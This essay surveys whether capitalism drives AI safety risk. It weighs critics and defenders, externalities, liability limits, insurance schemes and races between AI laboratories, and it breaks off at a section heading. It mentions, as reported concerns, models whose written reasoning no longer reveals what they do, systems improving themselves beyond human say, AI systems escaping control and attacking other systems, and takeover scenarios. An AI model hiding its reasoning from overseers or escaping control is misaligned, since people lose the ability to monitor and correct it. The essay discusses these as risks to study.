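# Does capitalism cause AI safety problems, or is it one institution among several that can be misapplied?

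## What it means to say that capitalism causes AI risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the study of how AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Its researchers worry about loss of control, in which a system pursues goals that nobody intended and people cannot stop it. They also worry about misuse by criminals or governments, and about accidents caused by careless development or release. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build most of the strongest systems and compete for customers, investors and researchers. Some writers conclude that capitalism is the main source of the danger. Others answer that markets are one of several ways to organise work, useful for most goods but wrong for a few, and that harm comes from using them where they do not fit.

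### The dispute in late 2026

The question made headlines in September 2026, when David Robinson, OpenAI's safety officer, and Jacob Coxon, a developer at Anthropic, resigned. Both had stopped believing that their companies took seriously the risk that new models pose to human survival. Nick Couldry, a scholar of media and social theory, starts from these resignations in *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026), published in the American socialist magazine Jacobin. He takes two fears from a blog post by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and insists that they are not hype. One is that models are close to recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems would take over the work of improving themselves and people would lose their say in where it leads. The other is that OpenAI is losing its means of checking the models it already has. Its staff have relied on reading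 a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out on its way to an answer, which has become a less reliable guide to what the model is doing.

Couldry thinks this would be enough to stop development in any reasonable world. Pachocki asked only for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the work so that safety research can keep up, and he defended self-improvement as the only way to stay at the frontier. Couldry reads that defence as a symptom of capitalism. He argues that a clash with human life is inevitable when people develop extraordinarily powerful computation almost wholly for economic ends, including corporate profit, economic competition between nations, and abstract efficiency. He acknowledges that three weeks after Pachocki's post, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had been about to release. But he doubts that such restraint would survive heavier pressure, for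 instance just before a stock-market flotation.

The journalist Garrison Lovely had been making a related case for longer. His Jacobin cover story, *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), opened with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who thinks of superintelligent AI as the next step in evolution, and then described a contest between capitalism and humanity. His 2026 book *Obsolete* is about what he calls the Obsoleting Project, an attempt by a small, enormously well-funded group to build machines that can replace all human labour. *“Sam Altman Would Hate It.” My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder* sets out the book's main idea, an "Alignment Polycrisis" in four layers. The technical layer is alignment in its usual sense, getting a machine to do what its makers want. The normative layer concerns whether the makers want the right things. In the economic layer, unregulated competitors do only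 as much alignment as helps them compete. In the geopolitical layer, fear of foreign adversaries helps create a race and drives governments and firms into it. Lovely proposes stopping the Obsoleting Project.

In *My Book Obsolete is Available Now!*, Lovely expects dystopia by default if the machines obey and doom if they do not. Capitalism has a different causal role in each case. If the machines obey, their owners end up with the wealth and power, and the harm is entirely economic. If they do not, the profit motive explains why anyone built them, but something about the technology has to explain why nobody can control them.

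In *Obsolete is a Financial Times Best Economics Book of 2026!*, Lovely lists praise for his book from the populist left, the centre-left, the populist right and the business press. Jacobin's review of the book, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), highlights his example of Elon Musk siding with a large service workers' union against the Democrat Nancy Pelosi and the right-wing billionaire Marc Andreessen.

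Data scientist Nathan Sanders and security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) argue in *Separating AI’s Technological Problems From its Capitalism Problems* that both critics and enthusiasts conflate the two kinds of problem. They say the technical problems include AI systems lacking context, mixing up facts and falling for stupid tricks. They treat who benefits from the systems, who pays for their energy and whether developers take publishers' work without paying as questions about incentives in a capitalist system. Their example is an AI assistant for a doctor. The same software could free the doctor to spend more time with each patient, or managers could use it to give that doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors.

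They cite Apertus as evidence that other arrangements can produce a model. Swiss universities, research funders and supercomputing centres built it on existing public computers, using only data that they had checked for licences. They would keep markets but make companies pay the energy and environmental costs of AI, tax and redistribute profits, enforce antitrust law, and oblige corporations to serve more people than their majority shareholders. They want to steer AI without slowing it, so they disagree completely with Couldry and Lovely about speed.

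The essay separates the two kinds of problem less cleanly than its title promises. It classifies flattery (models telling users what they want to hear) as a technology problem, but explains it by the developers' choice to train models that please customers, which is clearly a matter of incentives. The essay also has very little on loss of control, so it leaves open whether an AI system that escapes its makers would be a technical problem, a capitalism problem or both.

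### Four parts that can come apart

Capitalism is an economic system in which private owners, or people acting for them, make most production decisions under market competition. An economy can be more or less capitalist, and no country has ever left all production to private owners.

The definition combines private ownership, markets, competition and profit. Private ownership gives investors or founders the right to decide what a firm makes and to keep what it earns. A market is voluntary exchange at prices, and it can exist without private ownership of firms. Competition is rivalry for something that not everyone can have. Firms compete for customers, but laboratories also compete for discoveries and officials for promotion. States, which are organisations that successfully claim the sole right to authorise force in a territory, compete too. Profit is the aim of a capitalist firm, at least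 in the textbook case. In a few hard cases, some of these parts are present without the others.

| | Private ownership | Exchange at prices | Competition | Profit as the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor-owned AI company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worker cooperative | By its workers, with no outside investors | Yes | Yes | Partly; members also want to keep their jobs |
| State firm selling abroad | No | Yes | Yes, with foreign rivals | Sometimes |
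| Nonprofit laboratory | Private control, but nobody may take the surplus | Sometimes | Yes, for staff, money and discoveries | No |
| Public project such as Apertus | No | Hardly | Some | No |

An economy made up only of cooperatives would not be capitalist by this definition, because people would make decisions as members, not as owners of capital. The cooperatives would still compete with each other in markets. Members of a cooperative that built AI models might vote for longer safety tests than an investor-owned firm would run, or they might vote against longer tests to keep up with a competitor's launch.

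Each part of capitalism that might make AI dangerous calls for a different remedy. If private ownership is the cause, public laboratories should be safer. If the cause is the pursuit of profit, nonprofits should be safer, even private ones. If it is competition, changing who owns the laboratories does little, and the competitors need an agreement with each other. If the problem is that prices leave out harm to bystanders, a tax or a ban on certain sales might be enough.

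Couldry's word "capitalism" covers all of these, but the evidence in his Jacobin essay is mostly about competition. Pachocki said he continued in order to stay at the frontier, and a scientist in a government laboratory could give the same reason. Of the three economic ends that Couldry lists, only corporate profit is specific to private firms; a planning ministry can also pursue efficiency and national advantage. Rezgar Akrawi makes a stronger claim in *The silent bomb*, published in the socialist journal *Links*, and puts the core of the problem in "the structure of ownership and competition". His evidence is that the leading companies asked for a joint slowdown in September 2026 because whoever slows down alone will lose. That is good evidence about competition but very little evidence about ownership. Lovely is the most careful of the three on this point, since his geopolitical layer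 would remain even if governments owned every laboratory.

A theory of AI risk need not treat capitalism as a separate cause. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps, as machines become more competitive than people in almost every role. On its account, managers, officials and others who resist replacing people with AI eventually give way to those who don't. This pressure acts on governments as well as firms, though the paper also argues that companies make the problem worse by using their growing wealth to buy influence over politics and public opinion.

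### One slogan, two claims

The blog post *The problem is not AI* (2026) traces the claim that "the problem is not AI, it is capitalism" to the first volume of *Capital*, where Karl Marx wrote that it took workers time to distinguish machinery from capital's use of it. Marx had in mind the Luddites, English workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century and who, in his view, had attacked the wrong target.

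Applied to AI safety, the slogan can mean two different things. The debunking claim is that fears about AI are really fears about capitalism, so talk of machines escaping control is a mistake or a distraction. The causal claim is that AI really is dangerous, and that capitalism makes it so. Nobody can consistently make both claims about loss of control, because the first implies that the fear is misplaced and the second that it is well founded.

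People who hold either claim like to quote the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang. Sanders and Schneier quote him as saying in 2021 that "most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism." University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* records another sentence from that year, about anxiety over how capitalism will use technology. That sentence is closer to the causal claim, because it treats the harm from use as real. But Chiang was sceptical of the danger that most worries AI safety researchers. He had just argued in The New Yorker that an "intelligence explosion", in which programs design ever better versions of themselves, becomes less plausible the more closely one examines it.

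Chiang's reasons go back to his December 2017 essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, which takes up Elon Musk's scenario of an AI that is given the job of picking strawberries and destroys civilisation to turn the whole planet into strawberry fields. Chiang argues that technology companies already behave like this, pursuing growth single-mindedly and accepting other people's losses as part of disruption. He says the imaginary AI lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether its goal is a good idea. Corporations lack it too, because capitalism demands that the people who run them replace their own judgement of what is good with whatever the market decides. Both also escape outside control, the AI because those who imagine it assume that nobody can switch it off, and the companies because governments had barely regulated the internet.

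Chiang rejects the idea that big companies spread this fear on purpose to distract the public, and thinks the doomsayers are probably sincere. But in his view their fear does not reflect a real threat. It comes from technologists' inability to imagine moderation as a virtue, which leads them to picture a dangerous AI that resembles themselves. He worries more about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon. He asks companies to rethink how they practise capitalism but says outright that they need not abandon it, which is a mild remedy given how often people quote him against capitalism as such.

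The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied a month later in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), on his blog Slate Star Codex. He agrees that firms and hypothetical superintelligent machines are both optimisers, processes that push relentlessly towards one goal, and that neither has any reason to act on people's other values, even when it has information about them. But he rejects the inference that because the two are alike, one of them is not real. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, he points out, but nobody takes the existence of stars as proof that fusion power will never come.

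Alexander criticizes the essay's psychological argument just as strongly. He says that anybody can be accused of projection and the accusation always sounds plausible. For example, one could claim that Einstein imagined black holes because superstar physicists suck up university funding. The history does not fit either, since the modern worry about superintelligence came from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky before Silicon Valley's rich took it up.

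Alexander is right that a likeness between companies and runaway machines is no reason to stop worrying about the machines. But as commenters complained, his post gives no reason to worry about them either. One noted that Chiang did make an argument about AI itself, saying the idea of superintelligence is so vague that it could as easily be a benevolent genie as a destroyer. Another replied that if it could take any of a billion forms, we have no reason to assume most of them are safe to live with. By late 2026 the argument from vagueness had also lost its main support, because Pachocki was writing about specific failures to monitor specific models, and Akrawi could cite a case in which AI systems had escaped control and attacked other systems.

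Richard Seymour's version of the debunking claim is more suspicious of motives. His Jacobin article *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who warn of extinction are advertising their own work as important and deserving of investment. A day later, Leigh Phillips replied from the left in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) that the danger is real despite the hype.

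Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that worry about AI is not company advertising, and that such a plot would be remarkably stupid. He first cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics with nothing to sell. More than half put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10 per cent or higher, and 72 per cent wanted more priority for safety research. The survey does not show that the researchers are right, but it makes their worry hard to dismiss as advertising. Alexander also points out that Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, was discussing the danger with Yudkowsky in October 2013, when neither Anthropic nor OpenAI existed and he did not work in technology.

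This answers Seymour's sales-pitch argument fairly well. It is a weaker reply to Chiang, who never thought there was a plot, and it doesn't refute the claim that capitalism causes AI risk. One of Alexander's own examples even supports that claim. In 2017 Amodei, then at OpenAI, hired a policy and ethics adviser, Page Hedley, who told executives that a coalition of laboratories might avert an arms race. As Hedley remembers it, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how to raise more money and how to win. OpenAI was then a nonprofit and didn't set up its for-profit arm until 2019, so the pressure to race came before the profit motive, from the need for money and the wish to be first. But this is one person's memory of a quarrel, and a nonprofit surrounded by investors and rich donors doesn't show what a laboratory would do in a different economy.

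By 2023, Chiang had moved closer to the causal claim. In a passage quoted in *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (2023), he asks how to keep AI from becoming a willing instrument of companies that want to cut costs at people's expense. Couldry and Lovely both started from the causal claim. Lovely has friends who call capitalism the real misaligned superintelligence, and remarked that this is not exactly reassuring.

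An economic system could make a technology more dangerous partly through its prices. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is missing from its price. If a company sells access to a model and a customer uses it to attack a hospital's computers, the price of access doesn't include the hospital's losses. The same applies to harm to people not yet born, who cannot bid in today's markets.

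Markets supply too little safety research because it is largely a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone, whether or not they paid for it. A laboratory that published a reliable way to control AI systems would protect its rivals' customers without being paid.

Competition adds a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Every laboratory might prefer that all of them slow down, but each would lose by slowing down alone. But collective action problems can also arise without private owners, as when villages overfish a shared lake.

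### What counts as a cause

A necessary cause is one without which the effect does not happen. A sufficient cause produces the effect on its own. A contributing cause combines with other conditions to make the effect more likely or worse. Most causes that people argue about are contributing causes.

If a barn burns down after somebody drops a match, oxygen was necessary for the fire but far from sufficient. The match was neither necessary nor sufficient, because lightning could also have started the fire and a match dropped in wet straw goes out. An investigator still reasonably names the match as the cause, because she is comparing that night with other nights, when the barn had just as much oxygen in it. But if a fire breaks out in a chamber that welders fill with argon because they throw sparks all day, she looks for the leak that let the oxygen in. The chemistry is the same in both cases,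 but she names a different cause because she has a different normal case in mind.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie described a factor like the match as an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. The match, dry straw and oxygen were together enough for a fire. The match was a necessary part of that set because the straw and oxygen would not have been enough without it, but the set itself was unnecessary because other sets of conditions could also have caused a fire.

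Capitalism cannot be sufficient for AI safety problems. Capitalist economies made household appliances for a century without endangering humanity, so the technology must contribute something. Capitalism is necessary only if no other system could produce the same dangers, which is hard to maintain because governments also want the technology. Online commenters on Lovely's 2024 article pointed to the Soviet nuclear and biological weapons programmes as counterexamples. Capitalism can still be a cause in Mackie's sense, as a necessary part of a set of conditions that is sufficient for an outcome but is not the only such set. Rival firms, a technology that is hard to control and weak rules may together be enough for a disaster. Rival armies with the same technology may also be enough, but that would not stop capitalism from being a cause in the first case.

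Much of the disagreement is about what to hold fixed. Couldry compares 2026 with a reasonable world in which society stops developing AI, so capitalism stands out as the difference. Sanders and Schneier keep the technology and vary the institutions around it, which draws attention to corporate incentives. An alignment engineer holds the economy fixed and imagines better methods of control, so she sees the lack of those methods as the cause. All of them could be right. Couldry's comparison is the least informative, because a society able to halt AI would differ from the present one in more than its economic system. It would need a government strong enough to enforce the halt, and probably an agreement with foreign governments.

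Calling something the main cause of AI risk means claiming that it contributes more than any other cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 per cent under today's firms and rules, 8 per cent if governments owned the laboratories under the same rules, and 2 per cent if private firms worked under strict licensing. Private ownership would then contribute to the risk, but it would be the main cause only if the last two numbers were swapped. The risk also can't be divided into separate shares that add up to the total, because the factors interact, just as removing either the oxygen or the match prevents the whole fire.

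### The two views as testable claims

The cause view is that capitalism is the main cause of AI safety problems. If so, taking decisions about AI away from private, profit-seeking owners would reduce the danger more than any change that leaves those owners in charge. People who hold this view should expect public and nonprofit laboratories to be clearly more careful than companies with similar abilities, and companies to become less careful as commercial pressure rises. They should also expect non-capitalist states to have handled other dangerous technologies better than capitalist states have. If non-capitalist states ran the same risks for their own reasons, that would seriously weaken the view.

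Defenders of the cause view have one strong reply to the invented numbers above. They can say the 2 per cent is a fantasy because firms with so much at stake will sooner or later write their own licences. This is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it should control. So the cause view involves a prediction about politics as well as one about laboratories. It implies that rules restraining profitable and dangerous industries will not last while capitalism predominates, and historical evidence can count against that.

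On the tool view, markets are one institution among several, and harm comes from using them where another would do better. If this view is right, danger should depend on how well the institution suits the good being produced, and should fall when the rules change even if the owners stay the same. Failure to keep such rules in place in one industry after another would count heavily against the view.

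Unlike the cause view, the tool view also risks being impossible to refute, because whenever a market does harm, defenders of the view can say afterwards that a market was the wrong tool for the job. The view becomes testable only if they say in advance which features make a good unfit for sale, and then accept what that implies for AI.

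## Harms that market prices leave out

Long before modern AI, economists had a list of things that markets handle badly, including externalities and public goods. AI safety involves both. The view that capitalism is a tool that can be misapplied needs a test, set in advance, for when markets are the wrong tool. The list provides one, because economists did not write it to excuse the AI industry. But the most careful argument that capitalism causes AI safety problems also draws on this list, and most of that argument does not depend on a race between AI developers.

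### Who would pay for survival?

The philosopher Nikhil Venkatesh makes the argument in *Capitalism and the Very Long Term*. He is writing for longtermists, who think that the best way to help others is to influence the very distant future. In his experience they defend capitalism or say nothing about it, and he tries to win them over on their own terms, leaving exploitation and inequality aside. The argument runs roughly like this:

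1. Market prices reflect the interests of people who buy and sell, and leave out externalities.
2. Human survival is a public good, so people in markets pay for too little of it.
3. People in the far future cannot buy or sell anything today, so prices leave out their interests altogether.
4. Private investors discount the future more steeply than society should.
5. A capitalist economy will therefore spend too little on survival and take too many risks with it.

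Human survival is an extreme case of a public good, because nobody can be excluded from the benefit and one person's benefit leaves no less for others. Venkatesh imagines that Alphabet, Google's parent company, invents something that would make human extinction much less likely. Its shareholders would like to live, so the company has some reason to use the invention, but only if it costs less than the shareholders would pay for their own extra safety. Billions of other people would benefit too, but none of them has a reason to pay, because they would be protected anyway. Similarly, if Alphabet had a slightly useful AI that made extinction more likely, most people would want it shelved, but each would prefer that somebody else paid Alphabet to shelve it.

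Future people cannot trade with us directly, but their preferences may still affect today's prices through a chain of sales. The philosopher John Broome describes a forester who plants trees that nobody will fell for centuries. She has a reason to care what distant buyers will want, because she can sell the forest to someone who will sell it to someone else, and each price depends on the next one. Venkatesh answers that the chain can break, because a government might seize the forest, people might abolish money, or humanity might die out. However sure the forester is that people in ten thousand years will like cherry trees, she must be less sure that they will both like cherry trees and be connected to her by an unbroken line of owners. The chain also requires something that can be owned, and nobody can buy the survival of the species and sell it on.

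Discounting means counting a benefit for less the later it arrives. An investor who can earn interest will prefer $20 now to any later sum smaller than what the $20 would grow to by then. Venkatesh uses a rate of 1.7 per cent a year, the thirty-year average return, after inflation, on long-term US government debt. At that rate, $20 today is worth more than $100 in a century or $400 million in a thousand years.

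Society also has a reason to discount future benefits slightly, because it may not survive to enjoy them. Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change put that risk at 0.1 per cent a year. Investors face the same risk plus others, such as a political change that abolishes their property but harms nobody else, so they should discount at a higher rate than society. Managers discount even more steeply, because their firm may fail while the economy carries on, and they may retire before a long investment pays off.

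Discounting probably matters much less for AI than for the climate, though. Someone who expected a catastrophe in ten years and discounted at 1.7 per cent a year would still give it about 84 per cent of the weight of one happening today. If the people running the laboratories expect dangerous systems within a few years, as many of them say they do, impatience cannot explain much of their behaviour, and the lack of a price on the harm must explain nearly all of it.

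Venkatesh concedes that people not yet born cannot vote or strike either, so a government that answers only to the living may neglect them just as a company does. He replies that at least some people vote partly out of concern for others, while a firm that acts on the same concern loses out to its competitors. He imagines a second version of Alphabet, whose leaders care about future generations and refuse to release a profitable but dangerous technology. Investors who want a return move their money to less careful firms, and the chief executive loses her job. Her successor is also a moral person, but she releases the technology because she sees that if she refuses, a less scrupulous rival will take Alphabet's place and probably release something similar, and she will have risked her job for nothing.

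This story applies only if investors can punish a company for restraint and a rival is close behind. It doesn't fit the real Alphabet very well, because the founders have long held most of the shareholder votes and the advertising business can pay for the research. It fits a start-up that loses money and has to keep raising more.

Venkatesh concludes that the economy should become less capitalist, for instance through taxes and subsidies or by putting especially risky industries, including AI, under public control. Most defenders of the tool view could accept that. He is less sure of his stronger conclusion, that capitalism should stop being predominant, partly because it depends on the further claim that owners will block the milder reforms.

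### The argument from growth

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks concern for the distant future should make people more favourable to markets. Growth compounds, so a slightly higher rate today leaves later generations much richer, and market institutions have been good at producing growth.

Venkatesh doubts every step of this argument. Capitalism arrived alongside modern medicine, fossil fuels, colonisation, potatoes and caffeine, which may deserve some of the credit. Growing faster than feudalism does not show that capitalism will grow faster than whatever might replace it. Growth does not reliably make lives better, since it also brought factory farming and weapons of mass destruction. Nor can it compound for ever. He cites the philosopher William MacAskill's calculation that after 10,000 years of 2 per cent annual growth, the world economy would produce 10<sup>19</sup> times its present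 output for every atom in the galaxy.

His doubts about the history are the weakest part of his argument, since he himself mentions the comparison between North and South Korea, which is about as close to a controlled experiment as economic history gets. The limit on growth is a much stronger objection to Cowen. If growth has to stop somewhere, growing faster mostly means reaching the limit sooner, which benefits the generations in between, while extinction would be a loss to every generation after it.

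Suppose that a policy raises growth from 2 to 2.5 per cent for a century but carries a 1 per cent chance of human extinction. If humanity survives, people at the end of the century would be about 1.6 times as rich as they would otherwise have been. Somebody who cares only about the next few generations might accept that risk. But Venkatesh quotes 100 trillion as a conservative estimate of how many people are still to come, and if that is anywhere near right, no gain in one century's income could outweigh the risk. Cowen's own principle is also to seek the highest *sustainable* rate of growth, and growth that ends in extinction is not sustainable. This argument does not apply to markets in bread or telephones, which carry no such risk.

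### When the harm is bigger than the firm

Even leaving aside future generations, a firm can lose far less than the world does, because it can lose only what it has. Suppose a company has $500 billion in assets. Releasing a new model would earn it $10 billion but carry a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $50 trillion in harm. The expected harm (the probability times the loss) is $50 billion, five times the gain. But no court could collect more than $500 billion from the company, so its own expected loss is $0.5 billion. It therefore releases the model, expecting to come out $9.5 billion ahead.

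| | For the firm | For everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the worst happens | $500 billion | $50 trillion |
| Expected loss at a 0.1% chance | $0.5 billion | $50 billion |
| Highest chance at which a $10 billion gain still covers the loss | 2% | 0.02% |
| Most it is worth paying to halve the 0.1% chance | $0.25 billion | $25 billion |

The firm would release the model at any risk up to 2 per cent, a hundred times the level at which the world would want it to stop. Nobody in this example is unusually greedy or wrong about the odds, and the firm has no rival. But the example leaves out what customers gain. If the model were worth at least $40 billion more to them than they paid for it, releasing it would be a reasonable gamble for society too. The example also assumes the firm cares only about money, when its managers and owners would presumably prefer not to be among the victims.

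Lawyers and economists call such a firm judgment-proof: a court can rule against it but cannot collect. If a disaster kills everyone, there is no court and nobody to sue. An anonymous contributor to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 international experts, argued that companies hoping to automate the whole economy stand to earn trillions of dollars and would face no liability for human extinction. The same expert pointed out that this endangers the developers' own employees, who are exposed to the recklessness of every other company. This is one person's comment, not a finding of the survey, but the logic is the same as in the table.

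### What makes ordinary products safe

Many firms sell products that could kill people, such as cars and medicines, yet most of these products are fairly safe. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, asked why, and whether the same reasons would hold for AI. They answered that customers avoid products they know to be dangerous or pay less for them, a bad product damages its maker's reputation, victims sue, and regulators set minimum standards. They think this is also the most plausible explanation of why drug companies, which gain a lot from being early, don't cut safety to get ahead of each other. Older industries have to bear more of the cost of their own failures than AI developers do.

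These forces depend heavily on information. Passengers cannot inspect the software in an aircraft, and a large neural network is even harder to inspect. Its developer may not understand it either, and a developer that is wrongly confident will unintentionally spend too little on testing.

Customers also protect only themselves. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 cars because of a possible brake fault, which could have endangered pedestrians as well as the cars' owners. With AI, the buyer and the person harmed are often different people. For example, a court buys software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, and the defendant suffers if the estimate is wrong. Liability is supposed to deal with such cases, but Askell and colleagues pointed out that a company will give too little weight to catastrophes if it can't lose more than it is able to pay. They assumed throughout,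 as a worst case, that companies care only about profit. They thought this was false, and warned that treating companies as if they cared only about profit could help to make it true.

Market forces do seem to push AI companies to fix frequent faults that customers notice. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) mathematically models one company that supplies an AI system to several competing businesses. In its example, the businesses are travel agencies whose chatbot sometimes gives customers unqualified legal advice about cancelled bookings. An agency's cost for each sale is *a* + *b*/*n*<sup>β</sup>, where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained system, *n* is the amount of safety training, *b* measures how expensive the remaining faults are, and β > 0 sets how quickly training removes faults. More training always lowers this cost, but by less each time, so an agency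 stops when the next piece of training would cost more than it saves.

Competition generally leads agencies to spend more on safety than they would if they could agree on a level among themselves, because a safer chatbot lets an agency take business from its rivals. More competition isn't always better, though, because extra firms reduce each agency's profits and therefore its investment. The supplier may spend too little, because its training makes every agency safer but it has to bargain over its fees and captures only part of the benefit. In the model, a legal minimum level of safety raises investment, although a very strict one could drive the supplier out of the market.

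Tsoy leaves catastrophes out of the model, and they would be hard to add. The mechanism depends on the business paying for each fault and on faults being common enough for training to reduce them predictably, as when a chatbot invents refund policies. Neither condition holds when an AI model helps someone make a biological weapon.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats market failures as a separate category. It says that companies have weaker incentives to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that third parties often bear the costs. It leaves open whether existing liability law can deal with these harms. Victims may be unable to connect an injury to a particular design choice, partly because companies do not publish everything about how they manage risk. Responsibility is also spread among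 the model's developer, the firm that built an application on it, the firm that used the application and the individual user. AI agents that act with little human oversight make responsibility harder to assign.

AI is more regulated now than when Askell and colleagues wrote. The European Union's AI Act came into force in 2024, and a California law requires large developers to disclose their safety plans, but it seems too early to say how either has affected safety. The companies' own safety frameworks are voluntary and, unlike safety rules in aviation and nuclear power, rarely set a numerical limit on risk.

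*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes the standard economist's remedy of adding the missing costs to the price. It counts environmental damage, lost privacy, and the time and money people spend checking what AI systems tell them among those costs. A tax on electricity use would be fairly easy to calculate. The tax on the release in the example above should be $50 billion, which would lead the company to keep the model to itself. But if the true chance of disaster were 0.01 per cent, the right tax would be $5 billion, and the release should go ahead. Nobody can reliably tell those two probabilities apart for an event that has never happened.

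### Making somebody insure it

Insurers employ people who estimate risks for a living. They can turn a possible future loss into a yearly premium and charge careful customers less. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when this makes firms safer and when it makes them careless because someone else will pay. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, but the paper finds little reason to make companies insure against everyday faults. Developers already try to stop their models from making things up, because success would give them a big advantage over their rivals, and insurers already cover most of the small accidents that have happened so far.

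A company wins few customers by preventing a catastrophe that has never happened. Existing insurance policies almost always exclude failures of critical infrastructure, and their limits are low. Trout estimates that commercial insurers would cover at most about $20 billion for one company. In 2025, a bill of that size would have bankrupted some AI start-ups, and possibly OpenAI and Anthropic if their investors had lost confidence, but not Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. Anthropic looks financially stronger now, with revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 according to its securities filing, although it was still making an operating loss.

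Trout was surprised to conclude that limited assets are not the main thing distorting the industry. Trout does not think Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. The paper puts more weight on the race for market share, safety research that rivals can copy, the damage one company's disaster would do to the industry's reputation, and overconfident founders.

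This is compatible with the $50 trillion example because Trout stops at $20 billion, the limit of what insurers cover, and a company worth $500 billion can pay that. No company could pay for a loss of $50 trillion, and neither could the insurers, since property and casualty insurers in the United States have about $1.1 trillion in capital. At a 0.1 per cent risk, a fair premium for $20 billion of cover would be $20 million a year, which wouldn't stop anyone from making a $10 billion release. Insurance might still push companies to prevent smaller disasters that have the same causes as the very large ones.

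How much mandatory insurance pushes AI developers to be careful depends on its design. Trout warns against a law that makes many firms buy small policies, of around $100 million, covering all kinds of harm. Insurers would exclude catastrophes, and the biggest companies would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. The better version covers only catastrophes and applies only to the few most advanced developers. It requires each of them to carry at least $2 billion of cover and forbids both the usual exclusions and in-house insurers. Commercial insurers would probably refuse to sell policies much above $500 million, so governments would encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would then pay for the others' carelessness and so have a reason to inspect them.

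The model is American nuclear power. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, plant operators set up a body to inspect one another, and their mutual insurer now uses those inspections to help set premiums. Sceptics reply that the operators already had liability insurance at the time of the accident. Trout grants the point and takes it as evidence that mutuals do better than investor-owned insurers.

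*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also recommends a mutual insurer, along with catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest in normal years and lose their money if a specified disaster happens. It suggests making the rest of the industry pay whatever a bankrupt developer cannot. It favours strict liability, under which victims do not have to prove carelessness, so that insurers would work on preventing accidents rather than winning lawsuits.

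All of these schemes have trouble with losses that nobody has imagined yet. In Trout's case studies, insurers priced nuclear accidents reasonably well but did not foresee the terrorist attacks of September 2001. AI could also produce many claims at once, since hospitals, banks and other businesses around the world use the same few models. Insurance is a market remedy, but catastrophic coverage will not appear unless a government orders companies to buy it. Venkatesh would expect the companies' owners to fight the order.

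### A market economist makes an exception

James Miller has a doctorate in economics from the University of Chicago and wrote a free-market textbook. In *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, his 2024 essay on the online forum LessWrong, he says he loved markets and still credits them with making most people in rich countries better off than medieval kings. He also thinks markets are probably leading to an uncontrollable superintelligence that kills everyone.

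Miller starts with a noisy bakery, whose few neighbours can bargain with the baker, perhaps for free bread. If the bakery pollutes a whole city's air, too many people are affected to bargain, but a government can step in, as even imperfect governments have done in rich countries' cities. If the pollution is global, no single government is enough, and if the damage comes decades later, politicians have little reason to act now. Miller considers AI harder still, because people also cannot agree on whether it is pollution at all or when it will strike, and politicians do not understand how it works. Each step removes a remedy that worked for the easier problems, so he can defend markets in nearly everything else and still make an exception for AI.

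Miller adds that an AI researcher who expects disaster can justify staying, because quitting would only give the job to someone slightly worse at it. A commenter reasonably objected that this does not excuse a chief executive, who decides what the whole company works on. Venkatesh tries to answer this objection with the story about Alphabet, but the answer works only if the rival really is close behind.

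Another commenter cited the economist Ronald Coase's theorem that people can settle an externality privately if property rights are clear and bargaining costs are low. The commenter argued that AI is a problem because a takeover could destroy the governments that enforce property rights, and because nobody knows which systems are dangerous, so the solution is stronger property rights. Miller replied that his noisy bakery example was meant to illustrate Coase's case, and that property rights are not strong enough to solve AI risk. It is hard to see how they could be, since a right to compensation would be worth nothing after a takeover.

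Miller himself proposes letting AI companies collude. Adam Smith complained that people in the same trade rarely meet without conspiring to raise prices, but Miller thinks collusion could be useful here because a cartel would innovate less. He admits that the cartel might also become powerful enough to take over the world. A third commenter thought it would collapse before then because each member would gain by cheating. The same commenter doubted that governments would do better, given their failure to limit nuclear arsenals, but suggested that they could at least restrict the most powerful AI chips as they restrict plutonium.

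Miller took this as grounds for hope that governments could slow AI down. The commenter disagreed, and expected the work to move to government laboratories with unlimited budgets, where it would probably go faster. Miller's case against the market doesn't rebut this, because it shows why private firms will not stop but gives no reason to think a state would.

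## Races between firms

A race is competition in which the reward for being first is so large that each party gives up safety for speed. The firm in the $50 trillion example had no rival, and the harm it ignored fell on other people. In a race, firms can also knowingly damage their own prospects, even if they all fear a disaster and agree on how likely it is.

### Two firms and one disaster

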